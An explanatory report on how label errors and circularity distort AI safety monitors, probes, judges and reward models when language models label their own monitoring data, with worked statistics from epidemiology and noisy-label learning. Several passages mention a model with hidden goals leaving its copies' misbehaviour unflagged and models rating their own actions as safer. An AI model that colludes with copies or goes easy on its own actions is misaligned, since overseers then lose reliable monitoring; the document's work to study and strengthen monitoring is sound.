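# Circularity and label error when models annotate data for their own monitors

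## Who labels the data a monitor learns from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce more text than people can read, so the companies that run them rely on automated monitors. A monitor is anything that watches or scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal states. It might flag a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, or an agent that deletes files nobody told it to delete. Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Others are classifiers trained to read the text itself. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. A reward model also scores outputs, but it learns from labels that record which of two answers someone preferred, and developers use its scores in further training.

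A monitor needs labelled examples for training and testing. The labeller is the person or model that supplies the labels, for example by marking a transcript as harmful or harmless, or one answer as better than another. The monitored model produces the behaviour, the labeller labels examples of it, and the monitor learns from those labels.

A language model now often does the labelling, and sometimes it is the monitored model itself or a closely related one. This is circular because the monitor then learns from labels that depend on the model it is meant to check. If that model fails to recognise some harmful behaviour, it will also fail to label it. The monitor can then learn to miss the same behaviour, and a test won't reveal the problem if its labels come from the same source.

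### Where the circle can close

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect when a conversation might lead to serious real-world harm. The probe monitored Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the data. GPT-4o first wrote around 8,000 short messages, some high-stakes and some low-stakes. It then rated each message's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed messages with middling stakes or low confidence. They ran the rest through Llama, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained the probe to predict GPT-4o's labels from them. They tested the probe on six existing datasets, including doctors' notes and conversations with harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled those as well, and the researchers again removed the unclear items.

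A probe of this kind outputs a score, so its users must also set a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. They choose this threshold using labelled examples.

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, so this pipeline isn't strictly circular. If Llama took GPT-4o's place, the pipeline would be circular in its training labels, its threshold and its test labels.

Circular training labels are the most familiar problem. If the labeller regularly labels politely worded requests for help with fraud as harmless, the probe learns to do the same. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may simply reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". Circularity in the training labels alone need not do much damage. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, had a classifier label its own training data. The model reasoned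 at length about each item, learned to give the resulting label immediately, and repeated the cycle five times. It ended up scoring close to a model trained on the true labels. That result is credible because they scored the classifier against true labels that were not used in its training.

Label errors harm the threshold less directly. Suppose a developer will tolerate an alarm on one harmless transcript in a hundred, and picks the threshold that achieves this rate on a labelled sample. If the labeller has marked some harmful transcripts as harmless, and the probe rightly gives them high scores, they look like false alarms. The developer raises the threshold until they disappear, and similar transcripts then pass unflagged in real use. This leaves some evidence, because the number of alarms is visible and reviewers can check whether most are genuine, but they don't see the transcripts that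 scored below the threshold.

Circular test labels are the hardest to notice, because they distort the accuracy figure that would otherwise reveal a problem. Accuracy on such a test measures agreement with the labeller, so a probe that repeats the labeller's mistakes scores higher than an otherwise identical probe that avoids them. A larger test set doesn't help, since the new items carry the same mistakes. Filtering items by the labeller's own confidence can make this worse, because it removes many of the most disputable cases from the test. Readers can't tell from the published accuracy figure who labelled the data.

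Some researchers design their studies to avoid this circularity. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of models that diagnose why search agents fail, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested likely errors to human annotators, who checked each suggestion and wrote the final labels. The researchers left Opus 4.6 out of the three models they evaluated, so that no model was scored against labels it had helped produce.

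### Degrees of relatedness

A labeller and the model being monitored can be related in several ways. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies the relationships between a model that generates training data and a model that judges the results, and the classification also applies to labellers and monitored models. The relationship is closest when one model fills both roles. Models of the same family are different versions or sizes of one line, and they share an architecture and much of their training text. One model inherits from another if a developer made it by fine-tuning the other model (training it further) or by training it on the other's outputs. Either the labeller or the monitored model can be the one that inherits.

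Which family a model belongs to is usually public. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), for instance, each monitored model writes answers, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B labels them safe or unsafe, and a probe learns to predict the label. Anyone who monitored a Llama model this way would know that the labeller came from the same model family.

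Training on another model's outputs is much harder to rule out because, as Li and colleagues point out, most developers don't disclose their training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An outsider can't tell whether hidden lineage or something else explains the overlap, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

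### Why developers use model labels

Using models to label data grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices, guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. AI feedback has since become a default method, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and from late 2024 it spread to grading answers against written rubrics.

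The most obvious reason to use a model instead of a person to label data is price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The gap has since widened. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price at less than a cent for a model's label and $1 to more than $10 for a person's.

Speed also matters, particularly when the definition of harm keeps changing. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes cutting the time it takes to revise a policy and relabel data from months to hours. Another reason it gives for using a model is that reading harmful material all day damages moderators' mental health. The post also suggests training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes, which is roughly the pipeline described above.

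Agent transcripts are also very long. The failed transcripts in *SearchAuditor* average 65,100 tokens (word fragments), about as much text as a short book. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, covers more than 63,000 steps and describes labelling by hand alone as prohibitively expensive. It is also unclear whether people would label transcripts well. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the step at which an agent's run had gone wrong. Pairs of them named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than twenty steps apart.

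A strong model can do better when it labels the work of weaker ones. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to annotate conversations with much less capable chatbots, and says that this gap may account for part of its success. It adds that the gap is a difficulty for monitoring frontier models in real time. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger labeller, and the best one available may well be that model or a closely related one. The pressure to use circular labels is therefore greatest for the models that arguably most need monitoring.

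*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while model-generated data is the reverse. Collecting more labels tends to average out the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Measuring label error

To measure a labeller's mistakes one needs something to count as the truth. A gold label is the label taken as true, usually after careful human review or a mechanical check such as running a program's tests. Suppose that 1,000 transcripts have gold labels and that a model has labelled them too:

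| | Gold label: harmful | Gold label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label: harmful | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model label: harmless | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of harmful items, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the labeller labels harmful, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it labels harmless, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it labels harmful, here the remaining 90 of 900, or 10%.

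Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.7 for the labeller in the table. A perfect labeller scores 1, and one whose labels carry no information scores 0. Accuracy can be misleading here, because the labeller in the table is right 89% of the time, while one that marked everything harmless would be right 90% of the time with a J of zero.

The same measures apply to a monitor, but a probe outputs a score, so someone must pick a threshold before there is a table like this, and each threshold gives a different table. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform modestly at the threshold a developer needs. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged about 0.92 across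 the six test sets, but with the false positive rate held to 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

Those figures all measure agreement with GPT-4o. To check whether its labels were reasonable, the authors labeled 20 items from each test set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on high versus low stakes 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. This is some evidence that its labels are reasonable, but the samples are small, and GPT-4o's own filter had already removed unclear cases from the datasets.

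Gold labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, a judge's measured sensitivity reflects its agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. Some human labels are also partly a model's work. In *Failure as a Process*, two annotators reviewed every failed run and agreed closely, but both worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the agreement may come from the draft.

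Where a labeller's errors fall matters as well as how often it errs. Error is non-differential when its rates, given the true label, are the same in every group being compared, and differential when they are not. A labeller that misses a fifth of harmful outputs regardless of who wrote them makes non-differential errors. One that misses a tenth of other models' harmful outputs but a third of its own makes differential errors. The distinction comes from epidemiology, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies it to model judges, whose overall accuracy can't show whether a comparison between two groups is sound.

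Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a large difference of this kind. When Google's Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology exam questions, its J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, a model from its own family. Differential error need not come from this relatedness, since Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed almost as wide a gap between the same two models (0.38 against 0.09).

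Errors are dependent when labeller and monitor make them on the same items more often than chance would produce. This differs from differential error, because two systems can each have the same error rate in every group and still fail on the same transcripts. A monitor trained on a labeller's output is likely to share its errors, but models with no such link also make dependent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each 91–93% accurate, and found that they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of that overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because a wrong reference label counts as a shared error against every judge that got the item right.

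### Shared mistakes and slanted labels

People object to related labellers for two reasons. The first is that the labeller can make the same mistakes as the monitored model, even without favouring it. Kim and colleagues show that when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. On one leaderboard, pairs of models they tested agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

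A model's own dispositions may also slant the labels. The model might prefer text in its own style, or go easy on actions it takes to be its own. In the extreme case, a model with hidden goals would deliberately leave its copies' misbehaviour unflagged. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action for review. The authors think it very unlikely that these models were scheming, and they warn that leniency resembling collusion is not decisive evidence of it.

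Honest mistakes and bias in labelling need different remedies. A more capable labeller will make fewer honest mistakes, although Hossain and colleagues found that more accurate judges shared more of their remaining mistakes. Greater capability does not reduce bias in the same way, and a very capable labeller with hidden goals would be worse than a weak one. Khullar and colleagues used a design that can help distinguish honest mistakes from bias, in which the action stays fixed and only who appears to have taken it changes. Honest mistakes should remain after this change, while leniency towards the labeller's own work should shrink or disappear. The test does not detect a labeller's preference for its own style, because that style is still in the text. Detecting this preference requires gold labels for both the labeller's own outputs and other models' outputs.

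## How label errors distort measured rates, comparisons and accuracy

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model produces harmful outputs, and has a labeller mark a large sample. The share marked harmful is the measured rate. It counts the harmful outputs that the labeller caught plus the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

measured rate = (prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

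Fiedler applies this formula to model judges, where the rate being measured is the share of a model's answers that are correct. The labeller from the earlier table (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) gives a measured rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%.

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives a simpler form:

measured rate = false positive rate + J × prevalence

The measured rate starts at the false positive rate, even for a model that never does any harm, and then climbs more slowly than the true rate because J is below 1. When the behaviour is rare, false positives therefore make up most of what the labeller reports. The figures below are for a better labeller, with 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of only 1%:

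| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

When the true rate is below about 1.2%, this labeller produces more false alarms than correct detections. If a developer cut its model's true rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the measured rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

False positives and false negatives can also cancel out. The labeller with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets the rate exactly right when a third of outputs are harmful, although it mislabels 13% of all outputs. A developer might see the correct rate on a red-team test set, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and conclude that the labeller is sound. On ordinary traffic with a true rate of 1%, the same labeller would give a measured rate of 10.7%.

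A larger sample doesn't correct the measured rate either. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it does among five common myths about measurement error. Knowing the two error rates does help, because the formula can then be solved for the true rate.

### Comparing two groups

Often the developer cares about a difference, for example whether a new model misbehaves more than the old one. If the labeller has the same error rates on both models, the false positive rate drops out when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

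measured difference = J × true difference

Epidemiologists knew this result long before language models existed. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) credits it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and co-workers on using interviews to detect associations with disease. Gullen and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring, because the measured difference is never larger than the true one and is in the right direction as long as each error rate is below 50%.

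The shrinkage can still make a difference harder to detect. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 1%, and the labeller again has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The measured rates are 2.58% and 1.79%, so a model that misbehaves twice as often appears to misbehave 1.44 times as often. The developer needs about 2.3 times as many transcripts to detect the difference as reliably as with error-free labels. False positives cause the ratio to shrink. If the labeller made no false positive errors and only missed cases, both rates would fall by the same factor and the ratio would stay at two.

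Gullen and his co-authors also worked out what happens when the groups contain errors, as they would if a labeller both sorted transcripts by topic and marked which were harmful. With two groups of equal size and every error rate at 10%, the measured difference is 64% of the true one, compared with 80% if the grouping is perfect. Their derivation assumes that grouping errors are unrelated to errors about harm, which is doubtful when one model makes both judgements from the same reading.

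All of this depends on the labeller having equal error rates in both groups. Now suppose that it catches 50% of the bad outputs from its own model and 80% of those from another company's, with 1% false positives on both:

| | Its own model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 6% | 5% |
| Rightly flagged | 3.00% | 4.00% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.94% | 0.95% |
| Measured rate | 3.9% | 5.0% |

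The model that misbehaves more now appears to misbehave less, and the apparent gap is almost the same size as the real one. That model's true rate would have to exceed 8.1% before the labels showed it as the worse of the two. If both models had a true rate of 5%, the labels would show a gap of 1.5 points where none exists. The 30-point gap in sensitivity is an illustrative assumption, though Khullar and colleagues did find leniency of this general kind in some models.

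When comparing models on rare behaviours, unequal false positive rates are a bigger problem than unequal sensitivities, because they affect all the harmless outputs rather than only the few harmful ones. At a true rate of 1%, a 30-point gap in sensitivity moves the measured difference by 0.3 points, while a 1-point gap in false positive rates moves it by 0.99. Using realistic error rates from medical screening, Goldberg (1975) similarly found in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* that false positive rates, and especially the difference between them, caused most of the bias. A labeller that is slightly too suspicious of unfamiliar models could therefore distort a comparison more than one that overlooks many of its own model's failures.

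In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large reversed the ranking of two models when it graded their answers to maths questions. The true accuracies of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw labels showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. The difference in a judge's J between models can also depend on the subject. Gemma 4 31B's J differed widely between these two models in biology but was nearly the same for both in maths (0.64 and 0.67). A developer who checked the judge only on maths would have missed the difference in biology.

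### When error does not shrink the difference

The result that equal error rates shrink a difference has become a rule of thumb that non-differential error biases estimates "towards the null", meaning towards no effect. The rule still appears in official advice, such as EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* for European food safety assessments, which notes that the rule has exceptions. Researchers like the rule because it lets them argue that the true effect must be larger than the one they found.

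Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, object that the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study, and that the estimate from a single study can be far from that average. They simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, a risk ratio of 1.5. When the record of who was exposed had 80% sensitivity and specificity, the average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the simulated studies gave an estimate above the true 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, which would suggest that the exposure was protective. The simulated errors were in the exposure, whereas a labeller's errors usually concern the outcome, but chance affects a comparison of labelled outputs in the same way, and matters most when harmful outputs are few.

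The error rates also have to be exactly equal. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximately equal rates, with every other condition met, still push an estimate away from the null. When a behaviour is rare, even a small difference in error rates can hide or reverse a real difference between models. Suppose the true rates are again 2% and 1%, with 80% sensitivity for both models. If the labeller's specificity is 99.0% on the worse model and 98.2% on the better one, both measured rates are 2.58%. A slightly larger gap in specificity would make the better model look worse. Few validation studies are big enough to tell 99.0% from 98.2%.

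Thresholds can create unequal error rates even when the underlying noise is the same. Suppose a judge scores harmfulness from 1 to 10 with some random noise. As van Smeden and his co-authors point out, non-differential error in a continuous outcome need not bias an estimated effect, so comparing average scores may be fine. But suppose the developer counts every output that scores above 7 as harmful. If one model's harmless outputs mostly deserve a 2 and the other's mostly deserve a 6, the same noise pushes far more of the second model's harmless outputs above 7. Jurek's paper warns more generally that cutting a continuous measure into categories can easily produce differential error.

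When there are more than two categories, non-differential label errors can reverse a trend. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed cases in which such errors among several levels of exposure made risk appear to fall with exposure when it actually rose. The same could happen if a model sorted agent runs into low, medium and high autonomy and a developer then looked for a trend in misbehaviour across the three.

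A labeller's errors can still be differential when the transcript's author is hidden from it. The belief that hiding the author prevents this has an epidemiological counterpart, which is another of the five myths. In Van Smeden's example, people with a strong family history of disease may recall it more accurately and are also at higher risk, so the error depends on the outcome even though nobody knew the outcome when the question was asked. Similarly, a labeller that doesn't know who wrote an answer may still be worse at spotting mistakes it would have made itself.

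### Accuracy is the wrong thing to ask about

Economists and other social scientists now use language models to label news, interviews and legislation, and they face a more general form of the same problem. They usually fit a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with another variable. If a language model supplies the outcome labels, the estimate is off by the covariance between the labelling error and that variable, divided by the variable's variance.

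For two groups, the error in the estimated difference is the difference between the groups' average errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a case where a model scores one group too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2. The average error over everyone is zero, but the estimated difference is wrong by δ. In the two-model example above, the labeller understates its own model's rate by 2.06 points and the other's by 0.05, so the true difference of +1 point comes out as −1.01.

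That calculation does not use overall accuracy, and a more accurate labeller can produce a worse estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators recording adverse events in a drug trial where the drug's true effect was a coefficient of 1.0. Labels from an annotator with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two annotators were more accurate overall, but their labels gave estimates further from 1.0. One undercounted events among treated patients, which gave 0.37, and the other undercounted them in the control group, which gave 1.43.

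If labels are yes-or-no and the two groups are the same size, errors on 5% of all items can shift the measured difference between the groups by at most 10 percentage points. That is ten times the true difference in the example above, and the maximum is higher when one group is small, as it would be if only a few of the transcripts came from the monitored model. Because the shift has a maximum, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) overstates the problem for yes-or-no labels when it says that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias".

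A third factor alone can produce the pattern. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, simulated roads that had no effect on forest cover, which a model estimated from satellite images. They made the images look greener at some sites, as steep slopes do in reality, and made roads less likely at those sites. Roads then appeared to be associated with less forest. In a comparison of AI models, the length or topic of the transcripts could have the same effect as slope. If one model writes longer transcripts and the labeller misses more unsafe behaviour in long ones, that model looks safer even if the labeller doesn't favour it.

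Evidence from real labelling tasks suggests that such patterns are common, though much of it concerns older models. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 annotate interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, enough to mislead later analysis. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) asked five OpenAI models, up to GPT-5-mini, whether financial headlines from 2019 were good or bad news for the company, using nine prompts each. They then estimated how share returns related to the labels. Changing only the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimate and sometimes its sign. The conflicting labels can't all have been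 right, and human labels are needed to tell which were.

Ludwig and his co-authors also prove that model labels can safely replace careful human measurement in every possible analysis only if they match it everywhere. Any single analysis requires much less. For example, when comparing two groups, the average error has to be the same in both.

### Testing a monitor against imperfect labels

A monitor's test adds a complication, because both the monitor and the labeller make mistakes. Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The labeller flags 60 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. A developer has trained a probe on other transcripts that the same labeller marked, and now tests it on these:

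| | Transcripts | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the labeller flagged them | 60 | 57 |
| Harmful, but the labeller missed them | 40 | 3 |
| Harmless, but the labeller flagged them | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless, and the labeller passed them | 9,801 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 160 |

The developer sees only the labels, which mark 159 transcripts as harmful. The probe flags 147 of those, so its recall appears to be 92%. It raises 160 alarms in total, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, also appears to be 92%. In fact, the probe catches 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts, a recall of 60%, and only those 60 of its 160 alarms are genuine, a precision of 37.5%.

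Suppose another probe is equally accurate, also catching 60 harmful transcripts and raising 100 false alarms, but its mistakes are independent of the labeller's. It catches about 36 of the 60 harmful transcripts that the labeller flagged, and flags about one of the 99 harmless ones that the labeller flagged. It therefore flags about 37 of the labeller's 159 positives, so its recall appears to be 23%.

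*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives formulas for both independent and dependent errors. When the errors are independent, apparent recall is lower than true recall by the share of the labeller's flags that are false, multiplied by the monitor's J. Here that is 99/159 × 0.59, or 37 points, which lowers recall from 60% to an apparent 23%. When the errors are dependent, the formula adds a term for the flags that the monitor and labeller share beyond what chance would produce. The probe trained on the labels shares 21 more flags with the labeller than chance would produce on harmful transcripts, and 89 more on harmless ones. Those 110 extra agreements, out of the labeller's 159 flags, raise the probe's apparent recall by 69 points, and most of that increase comes from copied false alarms.

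A perfect probe would do badly on this test as well. It would flag the 100 harmful transcripts and nothing else, and the labels would confirm only 60 of them:

| | True recall | True precision | Apparent recall | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that copies the labeller's mistakes | 60% | 37.5% | 92% | 92% |
| Equally good probe with independent mistakes | 60% | 37.5% | 23% | 23% |
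| Perfect probe | 100% | 100% | 38% | 60% |

A developer who picked the probe with the best test score would pick the copy. In a related result with real models, Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key for others inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. A model that made no mistakes could score no higher than the key's own accuracy.

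The distortion from independent label errors depends heavily on the labeller's specificity. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated a medical classifier with true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, tested against model labels with error rates of up to 10%. By Subtil's formulas, at a prevalence of 10%, a labeller with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity would make that classifier's sensitivity appear to be 52%. A labeller with perfect specificity but 90% sensitivity would leave the classifier's measured sensitivity at the correct 95% and lower its measured specificity only to 94%.

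Cases missed by the labels distort a monitor's measured accuracy more when the monitor misses the same ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a reference test that never raises a false alarm but detects only half of all infections. If a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and its errors are independent of the reference's, its measured sensitivity is also 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

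Errors that a monitor shares with its labeller can make the monitor look better or worse than it is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show this for diagnostic tests in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*. When a test and its reference both have 80% sensitivity and specificity and their errors are moderately dependent, the test's measured sensitivity is too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence. In the 10,000 transcripts, the probe's apparent recall exceeds its true 60% only if it shares at least 96 flags with the labeller, compared with the 37 expected by chance. With weaker dependence, its apparent recall would still be too low.

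Training on the labeller's output is an obvious source of dependence, but there are others. Subtil and her co-authors mention tests that share a biological basis, and tests that all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, an unconnected labeller and probe could both catch blatant requests for a weapon and miss subtle sabotage of someone's code. Dependence can also be negative, when two tests detect different kinds of case. Detecting different cases would make a second monitor valuable, but evaluating it against the first monitor's labels would penalise it for doing so.

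Having people review only the transcripts on which the probe and the labels disagree can make the estimate of recall worse. Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. Subtil and her co-authors report that critics have strongly discouraged it and that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate, although their own study finds it preferable to the alternatives in some scenarios. Suppose that people review all 25 disagreements in the example without making a mistake. They correct nine false labels and add three harmful transcripts that the labeller had missed. The probe's apparent recall then rises from 92% to 98%, while its true recall stays at 60%. The estimate is still wrong because the review leaves out the 37 harmful transcripts that the probe and the labeller both missed and the 90 harmless ones that both flagged.

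Agreement with a labeller therefore measures a probe's accuracy only if we know how the probe's errors and the labeller's are related. A probe that catches 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts and raises 100 false alarms could have an apparent recall of anywhere from 13% to 100% against these labels, depending only on which transcripts it gets wrong. Adding more imperfect labellers doesn't by itself solve the problem. Statisticians can fit models that treat the true label as hidden and infer it from several labellers, but the simplest of these models assume that the labellers err independently. Other models allow dependent errors, but Subtil's paper cites earlier work showing that different assumptions about the dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

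## What a probe or reward model learns from wrong labels

The probe that scored best on the 10,000 transcripts had copied its labeller's mistakes. A monitor can copy a mistake only if the mistake is predictable from the transcripts. If a labeller misses one harmful transcript in five at random, the probe can't learn which ones will be missed, and the errors tend to average out. But if the labeller always misses polite requests for help with fraud, the probe can learn to miss them as easily as it learns to flag other harmful transcripts.

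A classifier trained on labels estimates the probability that the labeller would call an item harmful, which is not the probability that the item is harmful. Take a group of transcripts that all look the same to the probe. If the labeller flagged 30% of them, a score of 30% minimises the usual training loss, whatever share is really harmful. Write p for that true share. With enough data, the probe learns this score:

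learned score = false positive rate + J × p

This is the same formula as for the measured rate, applied to a group of similar transcripts instead of a whole population. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a general form in which both error rates can vary from item to item.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

In the simplest case, the labeller is as likely to miss one harmful item as another, and as likely to flag one harmless item as another. The learned score then rises linearly with p, so the probe ranks items correctly and only the scale of its scores is wrong. The labeller of the 10,000 transcripts had a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. A probe trained on its labels would give a certainly harmless transcript a score of 1%, a certainly harmful one 60%, and one with an even chance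 of being harmful 30.5%. A developer who flagged everything above 50% would flag only transcripts with at least an 83% chance of being harmful.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that two corrections work in this case. The first is to move the threshold to 30.5%, or to get the same effect in training by making errors on items labelled harmful count about 2.3 times as much as errors on the rest. The second is to change the training loss so that the label errors cancel out on average. Let H be the loss that the probe's score would incur if the item were harmful, and B the loss if it were harmless. For a labeller with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected losses are:

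- for an item labelled harmful, (0.9H − 0.2B) / 0.7
- for an item labelled harmless, (0.8B − 0.1H) / 0.7

A truly harmful item receives the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average loss is (0.72H − 0.16B + 0.16B − 0.02H) / 0.7 = H. The same calculation for a harmless item gives B. Training a probe to minimise the corrected loss on the labeller's labels therefore minimises, on average, the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The divisor, 0.7, is the labeller's J, and a smaller J makes training noisier. On artificial data, the methods of Natarajan et al. stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

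Some measures need no correction. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows this for balanced error, the average of a monitor's miss rate and false positive rate. Balanced error is lowest when the monitor flags every item whose p is above the prevalence. By the formula, those are the items whose learned score is above the labeller's overall flagging rate, which the developer can see.

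AUROC also survives, in a compressed form. Let a be the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless, and b the share of items labelled harmless that are really harmful. Then:

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b) / 2

The formula follows from comparing two items picked at random, one with each label. If both labels are right, the probe ranks the pair in the expected order with a probability equal to its true AUROC. If both are wrong, the probability is one minus that. If only one is wrong, the two items belong to the same class and the probability is a half. The formula weights these cases by how often they occur. For the labeller in the first table of 1,000 transcripts, a is 53% and b is 2.4%, so a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.72 and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have one of 0.70, which preserves their order but leaves less than half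 the true gap between them.

### Errors that depend on the item

These guarantees fail when some harmful items are easier to miss than others. In the example below, the labeller is bad at spotting polite fraud and too suspicious of angry messages:

| | True chance of harm | Labeller's sensitivity | Labeller's false positive rate | Score the probe learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request for a fake invoice | 90% | 20% | 1% | 18% |
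| Angry message that mentions a weapon | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |

The probe wrongly scores the angry message higher than the fake invoice, and more data from the same labeller reinforces the error. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that flags the invoice also flags the message.

Menon and colleagues found in 2016 that even when the rate of label errors varies between items, the best classifier at a threshold of 50% is the same as with clean labels, provided the labeller is right more often than not on every item and equally likely to err whichever class the item belongs to. But monitors seldom use that threshold. A developer who wants to flag everything with at least a 10% chance of harm would need a threshold of 14% on items where the labeller errs 5% of the time and 34% on items where it errs 30% of the time.

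The ranking also stays the same if errors are most common on truly borderline items and become rarer as the cases get clearer, given a further condition on how the two error rates differ. To test this, the researchers flipped labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. With 30% flipped, a simple linear model still classified 94% of new digits correctly. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who mostly make mistakes on hard cases. A labeller with a blind spot is different because it can mislabel cases that are clear to someone else.

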